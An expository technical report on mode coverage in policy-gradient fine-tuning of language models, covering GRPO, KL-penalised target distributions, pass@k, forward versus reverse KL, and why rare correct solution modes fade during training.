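# Mode coverage in policy-gradient fine-tuning of generative models

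## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to cover the modes of a reward?

Mode coverage is the number of distinct kinds of high-scoring output that a generative model still produces with usable probability after training against a reward. Developers first pretrain a generative model on a large body of text, images or other data, which gives them a base model that can produce new examples of the same sort. They then fine-tune the base model for a purpose, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples outputs, a reward scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Only sampled outputs receive a score, so a kind of output that would score highly but that the base model almost never produces may stay rare or become rarer. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can find and keep such outputs.

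Mode coverage matters when people run a model more than once on the same problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points to systems that sample many answers and choose among them by vote, search or an automatic check. For these systems, a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts is useful. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that diverse outputs also help people discover new mathematical solutions and algorithms, and that diversity reflects uncertainty between competing hypotheses.

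### Outputs, modes and rewards

For a given prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs. A language model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. Because single answers have such small probabilities, it is usually more useful to consider modes. A mode is a group of similar outputs, such as all answers that use one solution method, together with the group's total probability. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a trained distribution multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability.

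The reward is a number assigned to each output. It may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons of outputs. The usual training method, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models the probability that people prefer output 1 to output 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the preferences people expressed. A verifiable reward instead comes from an automatic check, and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

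The running example in this report is a prompt that poses a mathematics problem, with a checker that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The base model uses a common correct method, mode A, with probability 0.10 and a rare correct method, mode B, with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.899 is the probability of a wrong answer. Mode B doesn't matter to a user who wants one correct answer, but it does to a user who wants a second, independent solution. It may also be the only method that works on some other problem.

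### How a policy gradient changes the distribution

Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. A policy gradient is an update that raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a baseline. In its basic form, REINFORCE, the change to the parameters after the policy has produced output y for prompt x is

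Δθ = α (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

Here α is the step size, r the reward and b the baseline, such as an average of recent rewards. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The parameters move in that direction if r is above b and in the opposite direction if r is below b. The difference r − b is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

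Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an earlier standard method, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt and called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

1. The policy generates a group of outputs, say eight.
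2. The reward scores each of them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, which gives the advantages.
4. An update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, within a limit on how far one step can move the policy.

Suppose one of the eight answers is correct and uses method A, and the other seven are wrong. The mean reward is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.33, which changes the advantages to about 2.65 and −0.38. The Dr. GRPO variant skips this division. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient in that step.

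B's probability changes even though the group did not contain B. Suppose a toy model has one adjustable score per mode, a step size of 1, advantages without the division, and an update averaged over the group. A rises from 10.0% to 12.1%, and the wrong answers fall from 89.9% to 87.7%. B's score stays the same, but because probabilities must sum to one, the fall in the wrong answers raises B's probability slightly, from 0.100% to 0.109%. B gains only while the wrong answers are together more probable than A. If training continues and never samples B, B peaks at about 0.17%, is back at 0.10% by the time A reaches 90%, and has dropped to 0.01% when A reaches 99.9%. The toy model is only a rough guide, because all outputs in a real network share parameters. But Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the same possibility for a policy over many separate actions, where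 the total probability of correct actions can grow while that of the unsampled correct ones shrinks.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which is a cost for moving the policy away from a frozen copy of the base model, the reference π_ref. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. A larger β holds the policy closer.

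The penalty has several purposes. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that it preserves coherence, since a policy near the base model still writes grammatical text. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the standard guard against over-optimising a learned reward model, which produces outputs that score well because of the reward model's errors. The penalty is also meant to keep training stable. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without it collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end, with errors rising over training. But those models started from scratch, and the penalty tied them to a recent snapshot of themselves, so the result is better evidence for taking small steps than for staying near a base model. With verifiable rewards there is no learned reward model to over-optimise, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many recipes for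 training reasoning models now turn the penalty off. The next section covers which mix of A and B the penalised objective would favour under perfect optimisation.

### Pass@k: success over many attempts

The usual yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

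In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimate, which is the chance that k answers picked without replacement from n samples (n ≥ k) include at least one of the c correct ones. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the formula gives values that are too low on average.

The same formula gives the chance of seeing a particular mode at least once:

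| Mode and probability per sample | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the base model (0.10) | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| B in the base model (0.001) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% | >99.9% |
| B after a tenfold fall (0.0001) | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 55.9% |

Pass@k is more sensitive to rare successes when k is large. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a problem the model rarely solves, with probability p per sample, adds about kp to pass@k but only p to pass@1, as long as kp is far below 1.

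Average pass@1 on a benchmark can rise while average pass@256 falls, even though both increase with p on any single prompt. Suppose we add a second prompt to the example, on which only method B works, again with base probability 0.001. Before training, average pass@1 is (0.101 + 0.001)/2, or 5.1%. Average pass@256 is 61.3%, because 256 samples are almost certain to include a success on the first prompt and have a 22.6% chance of including one on the second. If training then raises the probability of A to 99.9% on the first prompt and lowers that of B to 0.01% on both, average pass@1 rises to 50.0% while average pass@256 falls to 51.3%.

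On the first prompt, pass@256 is about 100% before and after fine-tuning, even though B has lost nine tenths of its probability there too. Pass@k measures whether the model solves a prompt, not how many methods it uses, so losing a mode lowers it only on prompts that no other mode solves. A good pass@k curve is therefore weaker evidence of mode coverage than it seems.

The example also assumed that the two prompts share something, since training on one changed the other. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if every prompt had its own separate policy and training followed the exact gradient, no prompt's success rate would ever fall, so no reversal could occur. The reversal requires prompts to share solution strategies, though Liu adds that training on small groups can break this rule for a while. Results on real models differ. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize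 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models overtake their trained versions at large k, while in *AuXSpec* (2026), the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 256 on a task of writing program specifications.

### Keeping, strengthening and finding a mode

Much of the argument about rare modes runs together three different tasks, and a method that succeeds at one may do nothing for another.

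Keeping B means that it still has a probability of about 0.001 when training ends. The policy can keep B without sampling it, as long as updates driven by other outputs do not substantially lower its probability. Zhou's method tries to keep modes in this sense. On prompts where a handful of base-model samples contain no success, it turns off the reward update and applies only a penalty for moving away from the base model. Zhou states that the method does not discover solution modes absent from the base model.

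Strengthening B means raising its probability once it has been sampled in a group, and this depends heavily on the other answers in the group. B's advantage is 0.875 if the other seven are wrong, but zero if they are all A, because then all eight answers earn a reward of 1. Once A has reached 90%, nearly half of the groups in which B appears once have seven A answers, so a rare mode can be sampled and pass the check without becoming more likely.

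The policy finds B when it samples it for the first time. Before then, no update contains a term that rewards B, however high its reward would be. If the base model gives B a probability of 0.001, about one in 125 groups of eight samples contains it, so finding it is slow but feasible. A mode with a probability of one in a billion would take longer to appear than any ordinary training run lasts. Reweighting the rewards of sampled outputs cannot shorten the wait, because there is no sample of that mode to reweight. What the policy samples has to be changed with a hint in the prompt, an easier version of the task, or an example from elsewhere.

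### Out of reach at a stated budget

Even in the last case, the base model almost always gives the mode a probability above zero, so the mode isn't literally outside the model. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every output, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash?* and conclude that exact support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero, is of little practical use. They measure whether a model solves a question at least once in a fixed number of samples.

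One exception comes from how people sample. The common setting top-p = 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the distribution at each step, so an answer that needs a discarded token has probability zero. Any claim about which answers a model can reach therefore has to specify the sampling settings as well as the number of samples.

Whether a prompt counts as out of reach depends on the number of samples. Zhou counts a prompt as out of reach if 256 samples from the base model have at most a 40% chance of containing a correct answer, which corresponds to a success probability of about 0.002. The second prompt of the example is out of reach by that standard, though 1,024 samples would contain a correct answer more often than not. Wu and colleagues calculate that after zero successes in 8,192 independent samples, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the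 success probability is below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. A test of that size would almost certainly detect B in the base model, but could easily miss it if its probability fell tenfold.

Sharpening means moving probability among outputs that the base model already produces within a realistic sampling budget. Discovery means making an output usable when the base model did not produce it within a stated, large budget. The boundary between the two depends on the budget, and some of the disagreement over what reinforcement learning adds is probably about where to draw that boundary.

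The boundary between sharpening and discovery also affects how well developers can anticipate a trained model's behaviour. If fine-tuning only sharpens, a developer who samples the base model heavily gets a rough inventory of what the trained model might do, including unwanted behaviour. Discovery would make that inventory incomplete. Even with sharpening alone, the inventory can miss rare behaviours that training reinforces, because training draws far more samples than a tester does. *DeepSeekMath* used around 144,000 questions with 64 outputs each, or about 9 million outputs in a single pass. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 outputs, whatever the question, a tester with 8,192 samples has a 44% chance of never seeing it. A training run the size of *DeepSeekMath*'s would produce it about 900 times, and if the reward happened to favour it, each occurrence could make it more common.

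## Which answers does the KL-penalised objective ask for?

For each prompt, one distribution over outputs maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Researchers call it the target distribution, and a perfect optimiser would make the policy match it exactly. If a trained model rarely uses a good method, training may have failed to reach the target, or the target itself may give the method little probability. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the second reason is common, because many ordinary training settings define targets with little diversity, and that better optimisation would not help in those settings.

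### Deriving the target distribution

For a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average of

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where R(y) is the reward of output y, π is the policy and π_ref is the base model. Three steps lead to the target.

1. Since R(y) = β log e^(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β))].
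2. The product π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) does not sum to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, ζ, gives a proper distribution, G(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / ζ.
3. In terms of G, the objective equals β log ζ − β · KL(π ‖ G).

The term β log ζ does not depend on the policy, and KL(π ‖ G) reaches its minimum of zero only when π = G. For any β above zero, the objective therefore has a unique maximum at π = G. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits this result to work on reinforcement learning from 2010 onwards. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes G as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

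If all outputs in a mode earn the same reward, the target scales the mode's total probability by the same factor as the probability of each output. In the running example, the target multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e^(1/β), leaves the probability of wrong answers unchanged, and then rescales all three to sum to one.

| | A | B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0.10% | 89.9% |
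| Target, β = 1 | 23.2% | 0.23% | 76.6% |
| Target, β = 0.2 | 93.4% | 0.93% | 5.7% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.04% |
| Target, β = 0.001 | 99.0% | 0.99% | ~0% |

With a large β, most answers are still wrong. As β shrinks, nearly all answers become correct and B's probability rises to about ten times its value in the base model, but it never exceeds 1/101.

### Comparing two outputs

The sum ζ is impossible to compute for a real model, because it runs over every possible output. It cancels when we compare two outputs:

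log[G(y₁) / G(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

GX-Chen and colleagues draw most of their conclusions from this formula.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model. A is therefore 100 times as probable as B for every value of β. A weaker penalty changes only the split between correct and wrong answers, not the share of correct answers that use a rare method. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a policy that started with equal probability on each of 100 tokens. The reference distribution made one correct answer 15 times as probable as another, and the trained policy ended with the same ratio. Poor exploration cannot explain the result, since the policy sampled both answers freely from the start.

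If two outputs are equally probable in the base model, the ratio of their probabilities in the target grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable, and a gap of 0.01 makes it 22,000 times as probable. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for short answers, and A's answers are short while B's are long, B becomes about 2.2 million times rarer than A in the target at this β, although the developer probably intended only a mild preference.

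When one output has the higher reward and the other the higher base probability, β decides which of them the target favours. The two are equally probable when

β = (R(B) − R(A)) / log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]

Suppose that B earns 1.5, perhaps because the checker gives extra credit for a more general proof, while A still earns 1. The target then favours B when β is below 0.5 / ln 100, or about 0.109. At β = 0.2 it gives 84.6% to A and 10.3% to B. At β = 0.1 it gives 40.2% to A and 59.7% to B, and at β = 0.05 it gives 99.5% to B. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a toy problem with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. It predicted a flip at about β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

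The flip value falls only slowly as a mode becomes rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If B had a reward of 1.5 and a base probability of one in a billion, too low for an ordinary training run to sample it, the target would still favour it for any β below about 0.027. The formula applies whatever the reason for B's higher reward, so a mode that scores highly because of an error in the reward gains as much probability as one whose high score is correct.

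### When a missing mode is a failure of training

If the target gives a rare mode most of the probability but the trained policy never uses it, the search has failed. The target can favour a rare mode this strongly because the mode has a higher reward or because no other mode works on the prompt. No other mode works on the second prompt of the example, and at β = 0.1 the target raises the probability of B from 0.1% to 95.7%.

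The same holds for any prompt with rewards of 0 and 1. If the base model answers correctly with probability q, the target's probability of a correct answer is

σ(log[q / (1 − q)] + 1/β)

which *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves to be above q for every β. A policy that matched the target on every training prompt would therefore have a higher pass@k than the base model on each of them, for every k. So if pass@k falls on the training prompts, something other than the objective's solution must be responsible, such as too few samples or parameters that different prompts share. On test prompts the objective makes no direct demand, and the result depends on how training generalises.

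The case is different when a rare mode is only as good as another mode that already solves the prompt. A policy that uses A about 100 times as often as B has solved the first prompt correctly, and a user who wanted two independent methods would have to change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy does this by raising the rewards of good but rare outputs.

As long as there is a penalty, losing B altogether is suboptimal, but it lowers the objective only slightly. The best policy without B scores lower than the target by −β log(1 − G(B)), which is about β/100 in the example. That is a thousandth of the reward for one correct answer at β = 0.1, and a hundred-thousandth at β = 0.001. An optimiser that works from small groups of samples would have trouble detecting such a small difference.

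GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with a real language model probably shows both effects. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. They tried several values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which was more likely under the base model. The formula explains why training did not even out the two answers. It doesn't explain why one of them vanished, since the target keeps the base model's ratio, and it explains even less why some runs settled on 2. Those outcomes point to chance in the sampling, which the next section covers.

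### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, called the reverse KL, is KL(π ‖ π_ref), an average over the policy's outputs, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is an average over the base model's outputs. Many papers call the reverse KL mode-seeking, meaning that it makes a policy settle on one mode, and the forward KL mode-covering. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the contrast to Christopher Bishop's textbook on machine learning and to work by Thomas Minka.

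*TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, gives the usual argument that the reverse KL lets a policy collapse to a single mode "without penalty". When the target distribution has several modes, the forward KL grows without limit if the policy's probability for one of them goes to zero, but in the reverse KL, an output that the policy never produces contributes exactly zero.

The reverse KL penalises dropping a mode, because the probability taken from that mode has to go to the others, and their terms grow. Dropping one of two equally probable modes raises the reverse KL from zero to log 2, or 0.69, while dropping a mode with 1% of the probability raises it to only 0.01. The forward KL becomes infinite if a mode is dropped completely, but a rare mode can nearly vanish with only a small increase, since each term is weighted by the mode's own probability. If the forward KL is measured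 from the base model, cutting B's probability from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 0.016 to its term.

The contrast does hold when the policy can take only a limited range of shapes. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both peaks and the gap between them. When they gave each output its own adjustable probability, minimising either divergence produced the full two-peaked distribution. They class large generative models with this flexible case, which seems reasonable for a single prompt but less so for thousands of prompts that share one set of parameters.

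There is a further problem with applying the contrast to a penalty. A forward-KL penalty measures how well the policy covers the base model, and most of what the base model produces may be wrong. We can find the optimum by maximising average reward − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) with the probabilities constrained to sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ for some constant Λ, and therefore

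G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is the value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula assumes that the base model gives some probability to an output with the highest reward. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their base-model ratio here as well. The table compares the two penalties in the running example at β = 0.1.

| Penalty and reward for B | A | B | Wrong answers |
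|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, B earns 1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.04% |
| Forward KL, B earns 1 | 90.2% | 0.90% | 8.9% |
| Reverse KL, B earns 1.5 | 40.2% | 59.7% | 0.02% |
| Forward KL, B earns 1.5 | 2.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% |

With equal rewards, the forward penalty spreads probability more widely than the reverse penalty, but the extra probability goes to wrong answers and B gets slightly less. When B earns more than A, the forward penalty makes the distribution over correct answers more concentrated. B overtakes A at β just above 1, compared with 0.109 for the reverse penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty may not be mode-covering. They also prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution. Minimising the forward KL towards G would mean supervised training on samples from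 G, which nobody can draw directly.

### Why a forward-KL penalty can still help in practice

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for the common view in *The Choice of Divergence* and support it with experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On a test set from the same source as the training data, pass@16 was 75.0% for the base model, 71.8% after training with a reverse-KL penalty and 71.6% with a forward-KL penalty. On a second set of queries, the figures were 93.2%, 80.6% and 85.7% respectively. On mathematics problems, which the training had not included, average pass@k was 60.4% for the base model, 48.5% with the reverse penalty and 61.0% with the forward one.

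The direction of the penalty thus made almost no difference on the trained task but a large one elsewhere. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the direction. Li and colleagues' forward version applies the penalty only to prompts that the base model answers correctly in at least six of eight attempts, and it uses stored correct answers from the base model. The gains could come from training on those stored answers and leaving hard prompts unpenalised.

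*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives clearer evidence that the optimum and the training result differ. It proves that when rewards are 0 and 1, the optimum under either the forward or the reverse KL penalty keeps the base model's split among correct answers, but the forward penalty did better in its experiments. The researchers trained Qwen3 models first on mathematics and then on chat, and measured how much mathematical ability survived. On their scale, 100 is the ability before chat training and 0 is what remained after chat training without a penalty. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reverse penalty scored 26 and the forward penalty scored 73. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the reverse penalty did much worse than no penalty, while the forward penalty scored 45.

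The most likely reason is that the two penalties use different samples. A forward penalty uses the base model's outputs, which include modes that the policy no longer produces. A reverse penalty uses the policy's own outputs, so a mode that has become rare seldom contributes to it. But sampling cannot be the only reason, because both penalties still moved the policy away from the base model's split among correct answers in a small test problem from the same paper, where the researchers computed the average reward and the penalty exactly, without sampling. The policy was a neural network that shared its parameters across problems, which probably kept it from reaching the optimum on each one.

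*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that the reverse penalty worked better than the forward one for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that the forward penalty kept the outputs more varied than was useful. This fits the example above, where the forward penalty leaves 8.9% of the probability on wrong answers and the reverse penalty leaves 0.04%.

Many training runs also don't use the penalty that their objective specifies. The KL divergence has to be estimated from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of its value can still give a wrong gradient. GRPO usually adds an estimate of the reverse KL directly to the loss. For one-token answers, the average gradient of this estimate is exactly that of the forward KL, but for longer answers it matches the gradient of neither the forward nor the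 reverse KL over whole answers. Another common estimate, added to the loss in the same way, has an average gradient of zero, as if there were no penalty. Shah and colleagues obtained a correct gradient by subtracting this second estimate from the reward instead. Using the formula for G to predict a real run therefore requires knowing how the code implements the penalty.

### Training without a penalty

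*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training with β = 0 as a common choice for tasks with verifiable rewards. The objective is then the average reward, and every mixture of the best outputs is equally good. In the running example, a policy scores 1 if it always uses A, always uses B, or divides its answers evenly between them, so losing B completely is optimal but not required. If B earned more than A, the best policy would use B every time.

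A very small penalty is different from none. As β approaches zero, the target approaches a 100-to-1 split between A and B. At β = 0, that split is only one of many optimal mixtures, so the final split depends on the path that training takes.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study an ideal version of that path. Each ideal update maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. Training with only these updates would never change the split between A and B. They attribute the collapse seen in practice partly to random sampling errors that accumulate over many updates.

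An ordinary policy gradient would change the split between A and B even without sampling errors. If the previous section's toy model uses the exact average update instead of sampled ones, each correct mode's score rises at a rate proportional to the mode's own probability, so at first A's score rises 100 times as fast as B's. The update rule therefore still reduces B to about a tenth of its base probability, although the objective neither rewards nor penalises that fall.

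### Does a KL penalty preserve diversity?

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that a KL penalty preserves diversity, which seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' diagnosis from the same year. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path from a start to a goal. They assume that the model chooses each next node based only on the current node and the goal.

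Without a penalty, they prove that diversity keeps falling on average even after every path the model produces is valid. Their measure is the KL divergence from an even split over the valid next nodes to the policy's own split, and it never shrinks on average from one update to the next. With a penalty of weight λ, which plays the role of β, training can settle only where each next node k has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

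π_ref(k) e^(p(k)/λ)

where p(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out to be valid. This is the same exponential tilt as in G, applied to one step at a time.

The experiments used a very small transformer on a network of 100 nodes. Diversity was the number of different valid paths among 100 samples for the same start and goal. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but eventually produced only one path for each. With a penalty, it kept many paths but was less accurate. Increasing the penalty weight λ preserved more paths and lowered accuracy further.

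The proof that diversity keeps declining depends on Wang and colleagues' update having no baseline. Without one, every valid path the model samples becomes more probable, even when all the sampled paths are valid. GRPO's baseline cancels the update when all rewards in a group are equal, so this particular decline should stop once all answers are correct, though diversity can fall a long way before then. Huang and colleagues found that baselines of this kind reduced the loss of diversity in their own runs.

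Evidence from a larger model also suggests that the penalty helps. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. Without a penalty, the model was more accurate on problems similar to the training set, but its pass@k collapsed on a much harder set. A strong penalty kept more variety among correct answers but limited the gain in reward.

The two theories are mathematically consistent but make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compare training with a penalty to training without one, where a valid path can disappear without lowering the expected reward. GX-Chen and colleagues compare the target to a distribution in which all good outputs have high probability. A penalty preserves the base model's diversity among equally rewarded answers but adds none. In the planning experiments, the base model had learned from random walks through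 the network, so it probably gave many valid paths a fair share of the probability, and preserving those shares produces a diverse policy. In the running example, the base model splits the probability 100 to 1 in favour of A, so preserving that split produces a policy that almost always uses A.

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the reference does. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the probability stays above zero because, when it is close enough to zero, raising it slightly always reduces the KL term by more than it could reduce the reward. But the guarantee sets no minimum probability, so a target that gives B a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ satisfies it, even though no user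 would ever see B.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward itself, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. That description fits cases where good modes earn slightly different rewards, because a larger β then keeps the lower-scoring ones from vanishing. When their rewards are equal, changing β does not affect their ratio in the target distribution, so a developer who wants B to be as common as A has to change the reward or the reference model.

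## Why does policy-gradient training miss rare modes, and how rare is too rare?

The target distribution keeps the base model's ratio between two equally rewarded modes, but training often changes that ratio and can make a good mode nearly disappear. The ordinary policy gradient gives common modes larger updates than rare ones. Training can also lose modes by chance when it samples in small groups, and updates on other prompts can lower a mode's probability while the policy isn't sampling it. Whether a mode is too rare depends mostly on how often the policy will produce successful samples of it during training, which developers can estimate from the base model.

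### The gradient for a softmax over modes

Take again the toy model with one adjustable score zᵢ, also called a logit, for each mode, and softmax probabilities pᵢ. Mode i earns the reward Rᵢ, so the average reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼRⱼ. Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)Rᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼRⱼ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − J)

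The term Rᵢ − J is the advantage. The factor pᵢ appears because the policy samples mode i with that frequency. A rare mode gets as much credit per sample as a common one, but less often.

In the running example, J starts at 0.101. A's score rises at a rate of 0.0899 and B's at 0.0009, while the score of the wrong answers falls at 0.0908. The log-ratio log(p_A/p_B) equals z_A − z_B, and both modes earn 1, so it grows at the rate

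(p_A − p_B)(1 − J)

This is positive as long as A is more common than B and some answers are still wrong. The objective rewards both modes equally, but the gradient widens the gap between them because each mode replaces wrong answers at a rate proportional to its own size.

To find how far the gap opens, we divide the two rates, which gives dz_A/dz_B = e^(z_A − z_B). This means e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) stays constant throughout training. If the scores start as the logarithms of the base probabilities, the constant is 1,000 − 10 = 990. As A's score rises, e^(−z_A) shrinks towards zero, so e^(−z_B) can fall only from 1,000 to 990. B's score can therefore rise by at most 0.01, however long training lasts. By the time A reaches 99.9%, its score has risen by 4.6, and the ratio between the modes has grown from 100:1 to about 9,850:1.

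A mode that isn't rare can also fall behind in this way. If two correct modes start with probabilities of 6% and 5%, the same calculation gives about 92% and 8% when accuracy reaches 99.9%.

### The natural gradient keeps the ratio

The ordinary gradient treats equal changes in the scores as equally large steps. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, and for a softmax this removes the factor pᵢ, so that each score moves at the rate Rᵢ − J. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives this update for policies in games. The probabilities then follow

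dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(Rᵢ − J)

which is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. The log-ratio of two modes now changes at the rate R_A − R_B, which is zero when their rewards are equal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) makes the same comparison: the natural gradient conserves the ratios among the best-rewarded components of a mixture, while the ordinary softmax gradient does not.

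Under the replicator equation, pᵢ at time t is proportional to its starting value times e^(Rᵢt), which is exactly the target distribution for β = 1/t. Natural-gradient training therefore passes through the target distributions for steadily weaker penalties, while ordinary gradient training leaves that path at the first step.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to the objective itself. Its main theorem is the result derived above, that the log-ratio of outcomes i and j changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where a is the advantage. In its abstract, however, the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in rewards, whatever the optimisation algorithm. That rule holds for the natural gradient, and under it the log-ratio of two equally rewarded outcomes does not change. The loss of one of two equally good modes therefore comes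 from maximising average reward with an ordinary softmax gradient, and a different optimiser could avoid it.

The paper also argues that the leading outcome grows exponentially relative to the others, even when rewards are equal. In the running example, the growth is much slower because both advantages shrink as errors become rarer. Once nearly all answers are correct, the ratio of A to B grows only as the square root of training time.

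An experiment in the same paper supports its central point that collapse can happen even when exploration succeeds. On a small grid, a policy could reach one endpoint by 35 paths and another by 7, and both gave the same reward. GRPO with an added bonus for varied behaviour found both endpoints early in training, but finished with nearly all its samples at the endpoint with more paths.

### Why a KL penalty may act too late

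A KL penalty changes the reward in the gradient formula to Rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/π_ref,i), but the factor pᵢ still multiplies the result, so the penalty restores a rare mode more slowly the rarer it gets. Suppose that wrong answers have almost disappeared, B has fallen to 0.01% and β is 0.001. The penalty then raises B's score at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 200,000 times slower than A's score rose at the start. The target distribution still gives B about 1%, but the policy would take a very long time to reach it.

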